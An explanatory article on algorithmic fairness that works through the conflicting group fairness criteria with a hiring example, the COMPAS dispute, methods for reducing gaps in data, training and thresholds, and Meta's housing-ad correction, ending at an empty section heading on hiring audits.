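# Algorithmic fairness in practice: choosing a measure, correcting a system and checking it in use

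## The fairness requirement and the choice of a measure

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how computer systems that score, rank or select people treat different groups, and of how to find and remove unjustified differences in that treatment. These systems are used to sort job applications, estimate whether borrowers will repay, and help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Most of them learn from past records, so they can repeat unequal treatment found in those records. Even with sound records, they can make more mistakes about one group than about another. Researchers have proposed dozens of numerical measures of unfairness, but some of the best known are incompatible, so anyone who builds or checks a system has to choose between them.

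*Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021) advises developers to attend to fairness at every stage of a system's life, from preparing the data and designing the algorithm to deploying and managing the product, because a failure at one stage can undo the work at the others. Li and colleagues wrote the survey while at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, and ACM Computing Surveys published it in 2023. They offer three criteria for judging the result, called independence, separation and sufficiency. Each compares groups that differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race that should not expose anyone to unfair treatment. The criteria can exclude one another, and a team that follows the survey's advice will meet this problem early, but Li and colleagues give it little more than a sentence.

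All three criteria belong to group fairness, which compares statistics such as hiring rates or error rates between groups. Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar decisions. Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision stay the same if only the person's protected attribute were different. These ideas can also conflict. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) shows that an employer who wants equal hiring rates from groups with different scores needs a different cut-off for each group, so two nearly identical applicants can get opposite decisions. A single cut-off avoids this but leaves the gap in hiring rates. Individual fairness also needs a rule for who counts as similar, and such rules are hard to write, so practitioners mostly use group measures.

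### Three criteria in one hiring round

Suppose that 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for jobs, and that a system decides whom to hire.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Hired (selection rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Qualified applicants hired (true positive rate) | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants hired (false positive rate) | 100 (20%) | 40 (5%) |
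| Qualified share of those hired (positive predictive value) | 80% | 80% |
| Qualified share of those rejected | 20% | 5% |

Independence, also called demographic parity, requires equal selection rates across groups. This system fails the requirement because it selects 50% of one group and 20% of the other. A recruiter who never made a mistake would also fail it, by hiring exactly the 500 qualified applicants in one group and the 200 in the other.

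Separation, or equalised odds, requires both the true and false positive rates to match across groups. Here only the true positive rates match. Equal opportunity, a weaker version, requires only the true positive rates to match, so the system meets it. Li and colleagues illustrate separation with qualified candidates alone, but that illustrates equal opportunity. The difference matters here because an unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to get a job as an unqualified applicant from group B.

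Sufficiency requires that people with the same prediction have the outcome equally often in each group. It holds for the applicants who were hired, since 80% of them are qualified in each group, but not for those who were rejected, since a rejected applicant from group A is four times as likely to be qualified as one from the other group. Many systems produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the usual form of sufficiency for these is calibration within groups. For example, 30% of the people in each group with a score of 30% should have the outcome.

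### Why the criteria conflict

An engineer might hope to tune the system until every row of the table matched. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why that cannot work, using an identity that follows from counting. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The system correctly picks TPR × pN of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. A share PPV (the positive predictive value) of all its picks is correct, so each correct pick comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Divide the wrong picks by the (1 − p)N people who lack the outcome, and the result is the false positive rate, FPR:

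FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and for group B 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%, as in the table. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system makes no false positive errors. The derivation doesn't depend on how the picks are made, so the result applies to a human recruiter as well as a machine.

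The employer cannot equalize every measure across the two groups, but it can choose which one to give up. It could hold the positive predictive value at 80% and bring group A's false positive rate down to 5%, but it would then hire only 100 qualified people from group A instead of 400. Or it could give group B the same 20% false positive rate as group A. It would then hire 160 unqualified and 160 qualified people from group B, so only half of its hires from that group would be qualified.

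The same conflict appears in scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, asked for calibration within groups plus two balance conditions: people who have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who lack it. Call these averages y and x. Under calibration the scores in a group add up to the number of people who have the outcome, so the group's average score equals its base rate:

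(1 − p)x + py = p

In group A, where p is 0.5, this reduces to x + y = 1. In group B, where p is 0.2, it reduces to 4x + y = 1. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. Any other pair of unequal base rates gives the same result. Since scores run from 0 to 1, an average of 0 means that everyone without the outcome scores 0, and an average of 1 means that everyone with it scores 1, so only perfect prediction meets all three conditions. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and the conditions no longer conflict.

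*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) sets out the pairwise version for scores. When base rates differ, a score can satisfy both independence and separation only if it carries no information about the outcome, and both separation and sufficiency only if it predicts the outcome perfectly. No score can satisfy both independence and sufficiency, because calibrated scores would have to average 50% in group A and 20% in group B, while independence requires the same distribution of scores in both groups.

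### The COMPAS dispute

These theorems grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants in the United States from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked them against new arrests over two years. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that, among defendants who were not arrested again, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants medium or high risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Northpointe replied that Black and white defendants rated medium or high risk reoffended at about the same rate. ProPublica's own data support this, since 63% of the Black defendants with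 those ratings were arrested again, as were 59% of the white defendants.

Both sides had correct numbers, but one measured separation and the other sufficiency. The recorded base rates were 51% and 39%. Chouldechova argued that with base rates this far apart, a tool with equal predictive values must have unequal error rates.

The identity also shows how much each quantity contributes to the gap in false positive rates. In ProPublica's counts, the rate is 1.9 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. That ratio is the product of three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the higher true positive rate for Black defendants, and 0.85 from their slightly higher predictive value, which reduces the ratio. With equal predictive values and equal true positive rates, the ratio would still have been about 1.6. Some of the gap was therefore unavoidable for an imperfect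 tool with equal predictive values, and some depended on how the tool ranked people and where the cut-off fell.

Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate, while keeping predictive values equal, would mean missing around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. Criminal history did not fully explain the gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

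The data also contained a processing error that, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), had raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the predictive values substantially but the false positive rates very little, so it affects ProPublica's central finding less than it affects the figures in Northpointe's defence.

### How far near-equality goes

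The theorems concern exact equality, which few people insist on. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the conflict often fades once a team accepts small gaps. They took five real datasets, covering school exams, loans, diabetes and US census questions, and formed 32 pairings of a prediction task with a protected attribute. For each pairing, they used an optimisation program to look for a list of people on which false positive rates, true positive rates and positive predictive values were all close to equal between groups, without any loss of precision. The program found at least one such list for 29 of the 32 pairings. Bell and colleagues suggest that a tolerance of 5 percentage points is often enough when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20.

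Suitable lists are easier to find when base rates are near 50%. In a US task on travel time, base rates differed by up to 21 percentage points between racial groups, yet suitable lists existed at any size from 5% to 55% of the sample. In a German-language exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban pupils, no suitable list existed.

This result corrects the view that a team must pick one measure and forget the rest, but it proves less than it seems to, because the program used the true outcomes to choose its lists. Bell and colleagues reason that if a suitable list exists, so does a model that would select it, though they concede that the model could be as trivial as a table of row numbers. They leave open whether anyone can train a model to select such a list from people's features.

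Two rates can be within a few percentage points of each other and still have a large relative gap. Suppose the employer in the hiring example becomes much more selective, and hires 150 people from group A (120 of them qualified) and 60 from group B (48 qualified). True positive rates are then 24% and predictive values 80% in both groups. False positive rates are 6% and 1.5%, which are within 5 points of each other, so the system now passes on all three measures. Yet an unqualified applicant from group A is still four times as likely to be hired as one from group B, and the employer reached this result by turning away about three quarters of the qualified people in each group. Bell and colleagues are right that short lists make near-equality easier, but this is partly because short lists make some rates small.

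For COMPAS, the identity only just permits a labelling of Black defendants that comes within 5 points of the existing figures for white defendants on all three measures. That labelling would flag roughly 48% of the Black defendants who reoffend, down from 72%, and its predictive value would be about 64%. The arithmetic does not show whether the tool's scores could produce that combination.

A better guide to the room available comes from Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*. They consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole and show that two kinds of unfairness always add up to a fixed total. One is miscalibration, the difference in outcomes between people of different groups with the same score. The other is imbalance, the difference in scores between people of different groups with the same outcome. After weighting by how many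 people each difference affects and how far the groups overlap there:

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (group A's share of people with the outcome − group A's share of people without it)

Across both groups in the hiring example, 80% of the applicants hired and about 11% of those rejected are qualified. If these percentages are used as the applicants' scores, the mean squared error is 0.118. Group A makes up 71% of the qualified applicants and 38% of the unqualified, a difference of 0.33. Multiplying the error by this difference gives a total of about 0.039. Roughly three fifths of the total comes from miscalibration among the rejected, and the rest from the higher scores of unqualified applicants in group A.

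A correction that leaves accuracy unchanged, whether it works on the data, the training or the outputs, can only move unfairness from one of these places to another, and one that lowers accuracy increases the total. Elzayn and Goldin found this pattern on benchmark datasets, where many corrections mostly swapped one kind of unfairness for the other. In the formula, only better prediction or a change in the base rates can shrink the total. The total can be small even when its terms are large, because the terms have signs, so unfairness against group A in one place can cancel unfairness against group B in another.

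Other theorists formulate the problem differently. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes earlier work that requires calibration of the scores and equal error rates in the decisions based on them, so the two requirements apply at different steps. It then adds a model in which people adapt their behaviour to the decision rule, and in which equal error rates and equal predictive values can both hold. This result shows only that such cases exist, so an employer who wanted to rely on it would first have to know how applicants respond to the rule.

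### Choosing a measure

Official guidance rarely specifies which fairness measure to use. In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) reviewed frameworks including the European Union's AI Act and the 2022 White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and found that most promise accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias without ranking them or saying which disparities count. Bambauer and Zarsky also ask whether the decision needs to sort people at all, a question that should come before the choice of a measure. If the available information barely separates the deserving from the rest, a lottery or a queue may be fairer than a weak prediction.

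Where sorting does make sense, the choice of measure depends largely on who is harmed by each kind of mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives three cases. A screening test that leads to a second look does most harm when it misses someone, which favours equal true positive rates (equal opportunity). When a prediction leads to detention, a false positive jails someone who would not have offended, which favours equal false positive rates. A doctor who applies one threshold to a risk score needs the score to mean the same for every patient, which favours calibration. A high-risk label can also help the person who receives it. If it brings a defendant support instead of a penalty, the person who loses out is the one the tool misses.

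Reasonable people disagree most about which measure to use for detention decisions. Supporters of equal false positive rates argue that a defendant has done nothing to earn a worse score than a similar person in another group. But releasing someone who reoffends harms future victims, and Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender is anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. Someone who accepts the higher estimates will be reluctant to miss more reoffenders in order to equalize false positive rates. Defenders of calibration add, as Kleinberg and colleagues observe, that a judge who knows that a score of 7 means different risks for different races has a reason to treat the races differently. Neither argument defeats the other, since they concern different people, and the theorems rule out fully satisfying both.

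Error rates, predictive values and calibration are all calculated from recorded outcomes, so if the record is biased, a system can score well on every one of them and still reproduce the bias. Suppose that group B in the hiring example really had 400 qualified applicants and that past managers recognised only half of them. The audit would still show a true positive rate of 80%, but the real rate could not be above 50%, because the system hired only 200 people from the group. In criminal justice the recorded outcome is an arrest, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, the measured error rates are misleading. In health care, a tool that used past spending as a measure of sickness underestimated the needs of Black patients.

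Statistical corrections to the recorded data do not necessarily help. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The groups then appeared to be at parity by the usual measures, but data from audit studies, which test how employers respond to comparable applicants from different groups, still showed an absolute disparity of about 10%.

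Distrust of the record is the strongest reason to consider independence, because selection rates do not use the recorded outcome. Independence also suits decisions meant to share out access, and Chouldechova names employment and admissions as settings where people may want equal proportions or the law may require them. It has a drawback when the record is accurate. An employer who hired 350 people from each group in the example would have to take at least 150 unqualified people from group B, however good the system. Whether that is acceptable depends on how one interprets the difference in base rates. Some people see it as a fact about the applicants that an employer may act on. Others see it as the result of earlier exclusion, but disagree about whether a single employer should bear the burden of correcting it.

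A longer list of measures does not remove the need to choose. Smola and Smola prove that if the two groups' data differ at all, a system can pass every test on any finite list and still fail some further test. Passing every test on a list therefore cannot certify a system as fair. The further test may also pick up a difference that nobody has reason to care about, so somebody has to say which differences matter and why.

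Bambauer and Zarsky would accept a system as "fair enough" when its developers have made such trade-offs deliberately and the law sets no priority of its own. That standard is sensible for developers whose critics make incompatible demands, but it is easy to abuse, because developers can defend almost any result afterwards by naming the measure on which it looks best. As a partial safeguard, Bell and colleagues propose settling the tolerance before building the model, in consultation with experts in the field and the people the model affects. The measure should be chosen in the same way, and publishing the gaps on the rejected measures would let those people see how the choice disadvantaged them.

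## Reducing a gap through data, training or thresholds

A team that finds a gap can act on it at four stages, which Li and colleagues take in order: collecting the data, preparing it for the model (pre-processing), training the model (in-processing) and adjusting the model's outputs (post-processing). Earlier interventions need more access. Only the people who control the data can change what a system learns to predict, while a customer who receives only scores can still move a cut-off. But a later intervention has to work with whatever the earlier stages produced, including any bias in the recorded outcomes.

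### Choosing what to predict

These models learn to predict a recorded outcome, called the label, which often stands in for what the user wants to know. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), traced a large racial gap to such a stand-in. They studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital they examined, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. Black patients at that cut-off had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, although the algorithm did not use race as an input. The developers had trained it to predict medical costs, and care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of conditions.

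An audit that compared the scores with the label, cost, would have found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995, so the scores were close to calibrated within groups. The gap appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with illness.

To estimate the harm, they ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No retrained model reached that share, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses that year, which a working model would have to forecast. Changing the label had a smaller but still large effect. In new models trained on the hospital's own data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when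 the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The highest-risk patients accounted for a modestly smaller share of all costs under the chronic-conditions label than under the total-cost label, 12.1% compared with 16.5%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Using a label that combined health with cost then cut the measured bias by 84%. Doctors, who made the final enrolment decisions, had reduced it far less. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random from patients with similar scores. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect label, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on file.

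Li and colleagues advise on which examples to gather and who should label them. A sample that mirrors the population can include too few examples from a minority, particularly where the task is harder for that group. Speech recognition has this problem with rare accents, which most human annotators also transcribe badly. More examples and better annotators help in such cases, but they would not have helped the hospital, where a larger sample would only have made the cost predictions more accurate.

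### Reweighting the records

A team that has to work with existing records can still change how much each one counts in training. Kamiran and Calders proposed a simple rule for this in 2012:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

The numerator is the share of records that would have a given group and outcome if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. In the hiring example, qualified applicants get a weight of 0.7 in group A and 1.75 in group B, and unqualified applicants get 1.3 and 0.8125. The 500 qualified applicants from group A then count as 350, and so do the 200 from group B. The unqualified applicants count as 650 in each group, so both base rates become 35%.

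If group membership is an input and the model fits the weighted records well, reweighting multiplies the model's estimated odds of being qualified by 0.7/1.3 for group A and by 1.75/0.8125 for group B. A cut-off of 50% on the new scores then corresponds to a real 65% chance of being qualified in group A and a 32% chance in group B. Reweighting therefore acts like setting a different cut-off for each group, although nobody chose those cut-offs. If group membership is not an input, reweighting instead changes how the model uses the features that correlate with it.

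Reweighting requires training records that include each person's group, and permission to retrain. It is easy to try because the training algorithm stays the same. The result isn't guaranteed, because different models use the same examples in different ways, as Li and colleagues point out. This weight is also designed for independence, so a team that has chosen equal error rates has no particular reason to expect reweighting to produce them. Blinding, a simpler option on Li and colleagues' list, leaves out features directly related to the protected attribute, but the hospital algorithm shows that this can achieve little.

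Corrections of this kind also rely on the recorded outcomes. Resampling, a close relative of reweighting that repeats or drops records, therefore hid the hiring disparity of about 10% described earlier. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, found the disparity in data from a large audit study of age discrimination. According to *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), the direction of the measured discrimination reversed in some conditions. The remedy Sariola and colleagues found uses the audit data to estimate how much an applicant's age changed an employer's response and to correct for it. Few employers have such data about their own hiring.

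### Training under a limit on the gap

In-processing builds the fairness measure into the training itself. One common method, which Agarwal and colleagues published in 2018, turns the problem into a series of ordinary training runs:

1. The developer chooses a measure and a limit, such as a gap of at most 5 percentage points in selection rates.
2. The algorithm trains a normal model and measures its gap.
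3. If the gap exceeds the limit, the algorithm puts a price on it. Selecting someone from the favoured group now costs a little more, and selecting someone from the other group costs a little less.
4. It trains another model with these costs, measures the gap again and adjusts the price.
5. After many rounds it combines the models into a random mixture that meets the limit on average.

Suppose a wrong decision adds 1 to the loss and the penalty has reached 0.2. Rejecting an applicant whose chance of being qualified is p has an expected loss of p. Hiring that applicant has an expected loss of 1 − p, plus 0.2 in group A or minus 0.2 in group B. Hiring therefore has the lower expected loss when p exceeds 60% in group A or 40% in group B. When group membership is an input, this method also produces a separate cut-off for each group.

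Constrained training, unlike reweighting, lets the developer choose the fairness measure and set a limit on the gap. That limit applies only to the training data, so the gap can be larger among new applicants. The method also requires full control of training, and its random mixture of models can give identical applicants different decisions. Its main practical advantage is that it needs group information only during training, so the finished model can work without it.

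Adversarial debiasing, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the explicit limit with a second model, the adversary. The adversary learns to predict the protected attribute from the first model's output, and training penalises the first model whenever the prediction is right. A weak adversary can miss a signal that is still in the output, so a developer has to measure the gap separately before trusting the result.

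### Adjusting decisions after training

Post-processing adjusts a model's decisions without changing the model. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to reach equalised odds by randomly changing some of a finished system's decisions. The method needs two probabilities for each group: the chance that an original yes stays a yes, and the chance that an original no becomes a yes. With two groups, an optimisation program finds the four values that equalise both error rates across the groups with the fewest mistakes.

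In the hiring example, both groups have a true positive rate of 80%, but the false positive rates are 20% in group A and 5% in group B. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best solution leaves group A alone. For group B, let k be the share of hires that the employer keeps and r the share of rejected applicants that it hires at random:

0.80k + 0.20r = 0.80 (true positive rate)

0.05k + 0.95r = 0.20 (false positive rate)

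The solution is k = 0.96 and r = 0.16, so the employer withdraws 4% of its offers to group B and hires 16% of the applicants it had rejected from that group. It still hires 160 qualified people from the group, but the number of unqualified hires rises from 40 to 160, and the positive predictive value falls from 80% to 50%.

The system now meets equalised odds, but no qualified applicant is better off on average and the employer makes 120 more mistakes. The method had no information that could improve the decisions about group A, so it made the decisions about the other group less accurate to match. If an unqualified hire costs more than about 2.2 times as much as a missed qualified applicant, the cheapest way to satisfy equalised odds is to hire nobody, even though the original system would be worth using up to a ratio of 4.

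An employer that has scores, not just decisions, has better options because it can set a separate cut-off for each group. Exact equalised odds may still require a random choice between two cut-offs, but Hardt and colleagues note that equal opportunity does not. Allowing a small gap can also remove the need for random choice. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) gives an example where a tolerance of 5 percentage points is enough.

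To set the probabilities or cut-offs for post-processing, a team needs past outputs with each person's group and recorded outcome. To apply them, it needs only the output and the group. It does not need access to the model or its other inputs, but many organisations do not record people's groups. Because the recorded outcome defines the error rates, post-processing also cannot detect a bad label. For example, hospital staff who checked their risk scores against costs, the bad label in that case, would have found almost nothing to correct.

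### How the methods compare

Theoretical results differ on whether correcting a model's decisions after training is good enough. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) proved in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* that such a correction can be far from the best achievable result. They concluded that fairness has to enter the learning process, since a model trained only for accuracy may discard information that a fair model needs. Hardt and colleagues had earlier proved that if the original scores are close to the best possible predictions, the adjusted decisions are close to the best possible under equalised odds. Which result matters more in practice depends on how close ordinary models come to the best possible predictions.

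Cruz and Hardt tested this by training 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from the US census, and comparing accuracy with the gap in error rates. Some were ordinary models, and others used one of two pre-processing or three in-processing methods, with 50 random settings for each combination of method and model. Earlier comparisons had often been unfair to post-processing, because they required it to reach exact equality while allowing other methods a small gap, and they sometimes applied it to a weaker model. Cruz and Hardt allowed every method the same gap. They also removed the fairness correction from each model by choosing new cut-offs for accuracy alone, a step they call unprocessing. They then took the model that was most accurate after this step and gave it group-specific cut-offs.

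Those cut-offs matched or beat every other method on all the datasets, at every size of gap. Pre-processing did poorly. Agarwal and colleagues' method was among the best of the others, but took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model. Hardt helped to invent the winning method, but the code and detailed results are public. The worked examples above make the result less surprising. If reweighting and constrained training mostly produce group-specific cut-offs indirectly, a developer who sets them directly on the best available scores should do at least as well.

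The finding applies only to tables of data, not images or text, and only to the gap in error rates. Training methods designed for fairness are still worth including among the candidates, because on three of the five main census tasks, one of them produced the model that was most accurate after unprocessing.

A developer who applies cut-offs to a single new problem may get less consistent results. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla tested the widely used threshold optimiser from the open-source Fairlearn toolkit in eight evaluations covering areas such as lending, criminal justice and education. The tool narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap was initially above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where the gap was initially below 5 points.

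Most of the failures with large gaps arose because the gap was measured between the most and least favoured groups, however small they were. The COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. With groups of fewer than 30 people left out, the tool succeeded in 13 of the 14 cases. The remaining failure involved a random forest, a type of model that can fit its training records almost perfectly, so cut-offs chosen on those records work poorly for new people. When Narla chose the cut-offs on separate records, the gap fell from 23.5 points to 0.7 instead of rising to 36.3.

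There is less evidence for the warning about small gaps. Two of the three cases that got worse come from a single set of agricultural loans, where the groups were types of business. The largest increase in a gap was from 0.9 to 3.1 points. Leaving a very small gap alone is still sensible, because any correction can add more error than it removes.

Correcting a gap can also leave the disadvantaged group worse off, as in Narla's test on loans from the American company Lending Club. The original model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. After the correction, the ratio was close to 1, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, up from under 4% and twice the actual rate. The fairness constraint was not the only cause, because the tool also switched the model's objective to balanced accuracy,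 which gives defaulters as a group the same weight as everyone else combined. With well-calibrated scores and a default rate of 20%, that switch alone would lower the cut-off for predicting default from 50% to about 20%. Narla did not run the comparison that would separate the two effects.

Data corrections had a worse record in Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026). *Failing on Bias Mitigation* predicted crime rates in the wards, or electoral districts, of the English city of Bristol. It compared the size of the errors between wards where a racial or religious group made up a high share of residents and wards where it made up a low share. It tested four corrections: duplicating records, blending them into new ones, adding noise to copies, and reweighting them. When the models learned from 2016 to 2021 and predicted 2022, only 3 of the 64 combinations of correction, model type (four) and population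 group (four) narrowed the gap by more than 25%. Some made it much worse. For wards with a high share of Chinese residents, adding noise raised one neural network's gap from 13 to 24 crimes per 1,000 people. In a separate test, removing race and religion from the inputs left the gap for those wards almost unchanged.

Bo and colleagues attribute the failure to the data, because the pandemic changed crime rates, a new rule changed who could receive free school meals, and the census that supplies race and religion takes place only once a decade. Shifts over time probably explain part of the failure but not most of it, because a random split of the same years produced only 6 successes. The study did not test group-specific cut-offs or training under an explicit limit on the gap. It is therefore good evidence against routine rebalancing, though from only one city, and weaker evidence that nothing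 would have worked.

### An order of choice

A developer with full access should first check the label by comparing the scores with a second measure of what the decision is about, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with illness. The developer should then look for better data on the groups for which the model makes most mistakes, since better prediction can reduce total unfairness, while other corrections mostly redistribute it. After that, the developer can train the most accurate model possible, with fairness methods among the candidates, and use records held out of training to set a cut-off for each group. If the law or a lack of data rules out using a person's group at the time of decision, constrained training is the better choice. Reweighting takes little effort to try along the way.

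Someone who sees only a system's outputs has fewer options. If the system supplies only decisions, they should first ask for scores. With scores, recorded outcomes and group membership, they can set cut-offs for groups large enough to measure and leave very small gaps alone. Before adopting the new cut-offs, they need to check how many people in each group would receive each decision, because a ratio near 1 can hide a result like Lending Club's. If the label is wrong, they can only persuade the supplier to change it or stop using the system for that decision.

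## Keeping a live system fair: advertising, hiring and monitoring

The corrections described so far assume that a team has access to the model, the outcomes and each person's group. Operators of live systems rarely have all three. Many companies don't know their users' race, and many buy their models from a vendor that won't let them inspect them. The population also shifts, as it did between the training and test years in the Bristol crime data, so a gap that was small at release can grow. The law may also forbid using a separate cut-off for each group, the method that did best in Cruz and Hardt's comparison.

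### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, built one of the few fairness corrections with public numerical targets. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued the company over the algorithms that choose who sees a housing ad. It alleged that the algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex, so the people who saw an ad differed from the audience the advertiser had chosen. According to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta settled within days, paid a civil penalty of $115,054 (the legal maximum) and agreed to develop a correction called the Variance Reduction System. Meta announced the system's launch for housing ads in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) and extended it to job and credit ads later that year.

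Users report their own sex, but Meta has to estimate race. It uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose that 70% of people with a user's surname are white and 30% are Black, and that a Black American is five times as likely as a white American to live in the user's postal area. The weights are then 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for white and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for Black, so the chance that the user is Black is 1.5 / 2.2, or about 68%. Such estimates are often wrong about individuals, but Meta uses them only to measure the make-up of an audience.

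The system next compares two sets of shares. One is each group's share of all the ad impressions (single showings of any ad) that the eligible audience received over the past 30 days. The other is each group's share of the impressions for this ad. Meta calls the difference "variance", though it is not the statistical quantity of that name:

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

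If men account for 45% of the eligible impressions but only 30% of the ad's, the variance is 15%, meaning that 15% of the ad's impressions would have to move from women to men to close the gap. This measure is a form of independence because it ignores who would respond to the ad.

To move impressions, Meta changes its bids. Every time it can show someone an ad, it holds an auction, and the ad with the highest total value wins:

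total value = bid × estimated chance that the person acts on the ad + quality score

An ad with a bid of $2, a 5% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.02 has a value of 0.12, and loses to a rival ad worth 0.13. If men have seen too little of the ad, the system might multiply its bid for a male user by 1.2, which raises the value to 0.14 and lets the ad win. The software that picks the direction of the adjustment uses the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user to predict which adjustment will reduce the variance. It doesn't receive the user's race or sex, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if the method works, the effect is the same as using the protected attributes directly.

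*Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* (U.S. Department of Justice, January 2023) sets out the compliance targets. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep variance by sex at or below 10% for 91.7% of housing ads, and variance by estimated race at or below 10% for 81.0%. These targets apply to ads with at least 1,000 impressions, and slightly lower targets apply to ads with at least 300. Guidehouse, an outside reviewer, verified that Meta met the agreed standards, but it used aggregate figures that Meta supplied and ran no test ads.

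For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran such a test as ordinary advertisers. They bought 36 pairs of ads and ran each ad for 24 hours on a $20 budget. The two ads in each pair were identical, but they declared one as a housing ad, which switched the system on. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, so they used ads for hair products, golf, education, insurance and finance instead. They drew the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women.

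The system met the settlement's requirements. In all 18 pairs that tested race, variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them it fell below 5%. Variance by sex was mostly under 5% even without the system. Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that ran with the system on. This makes the system look somewhat better than an independent baseline would, because those ads are being measured against their own average.

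Ads under the system also reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, the gap narrowed while both groups saw less of the ad. The voluntary extension to job and credit ads appeared weak. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair ad as a job or credit ad, 55–60% of its audience was Black, compared with 60–65% without the system and 43–44% when it was declared as a housing ad. That comparison rests on one ad and three audiences, though the difference is large.

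The targets have two gaps. They are based on impressions, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly balanced. They also give every ad above the minimum equal weight. Using Meta's public data on political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that a company could exempt 79% of all impressions by leaving out the largest 19% of ads, as the race target permits. They did not show that Meta does this. Counting the number of different people reached, with separate quotas for large and small campaigns, would remove both problems.

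Splitting an ad's budget equally among demographic groups may be a cheaper correction than Meta's system. Imana and colleagues split the same $20 equally among four campaigns, one for each combination of race and sex, and in the great majority of comparisons this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Platforms do not let US advertisers target housing, credit or job ads by demographic group (*Into the Unknown*, 2026), so Meta would have to split the budget for real housing ads.

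Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, and neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced what followed. *Into the Unknown*, from May 2026, describes the system as operating. On 9 July, ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, recorded that Meta still required US advertisers to declare housing, job and financial ads. That declaration triggers the correction, but it also restricts targeting, so the requirement alone does not prove that Meta still adjusts delivery or meets the old targets.

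### Hiring audits and the four-fifths rule

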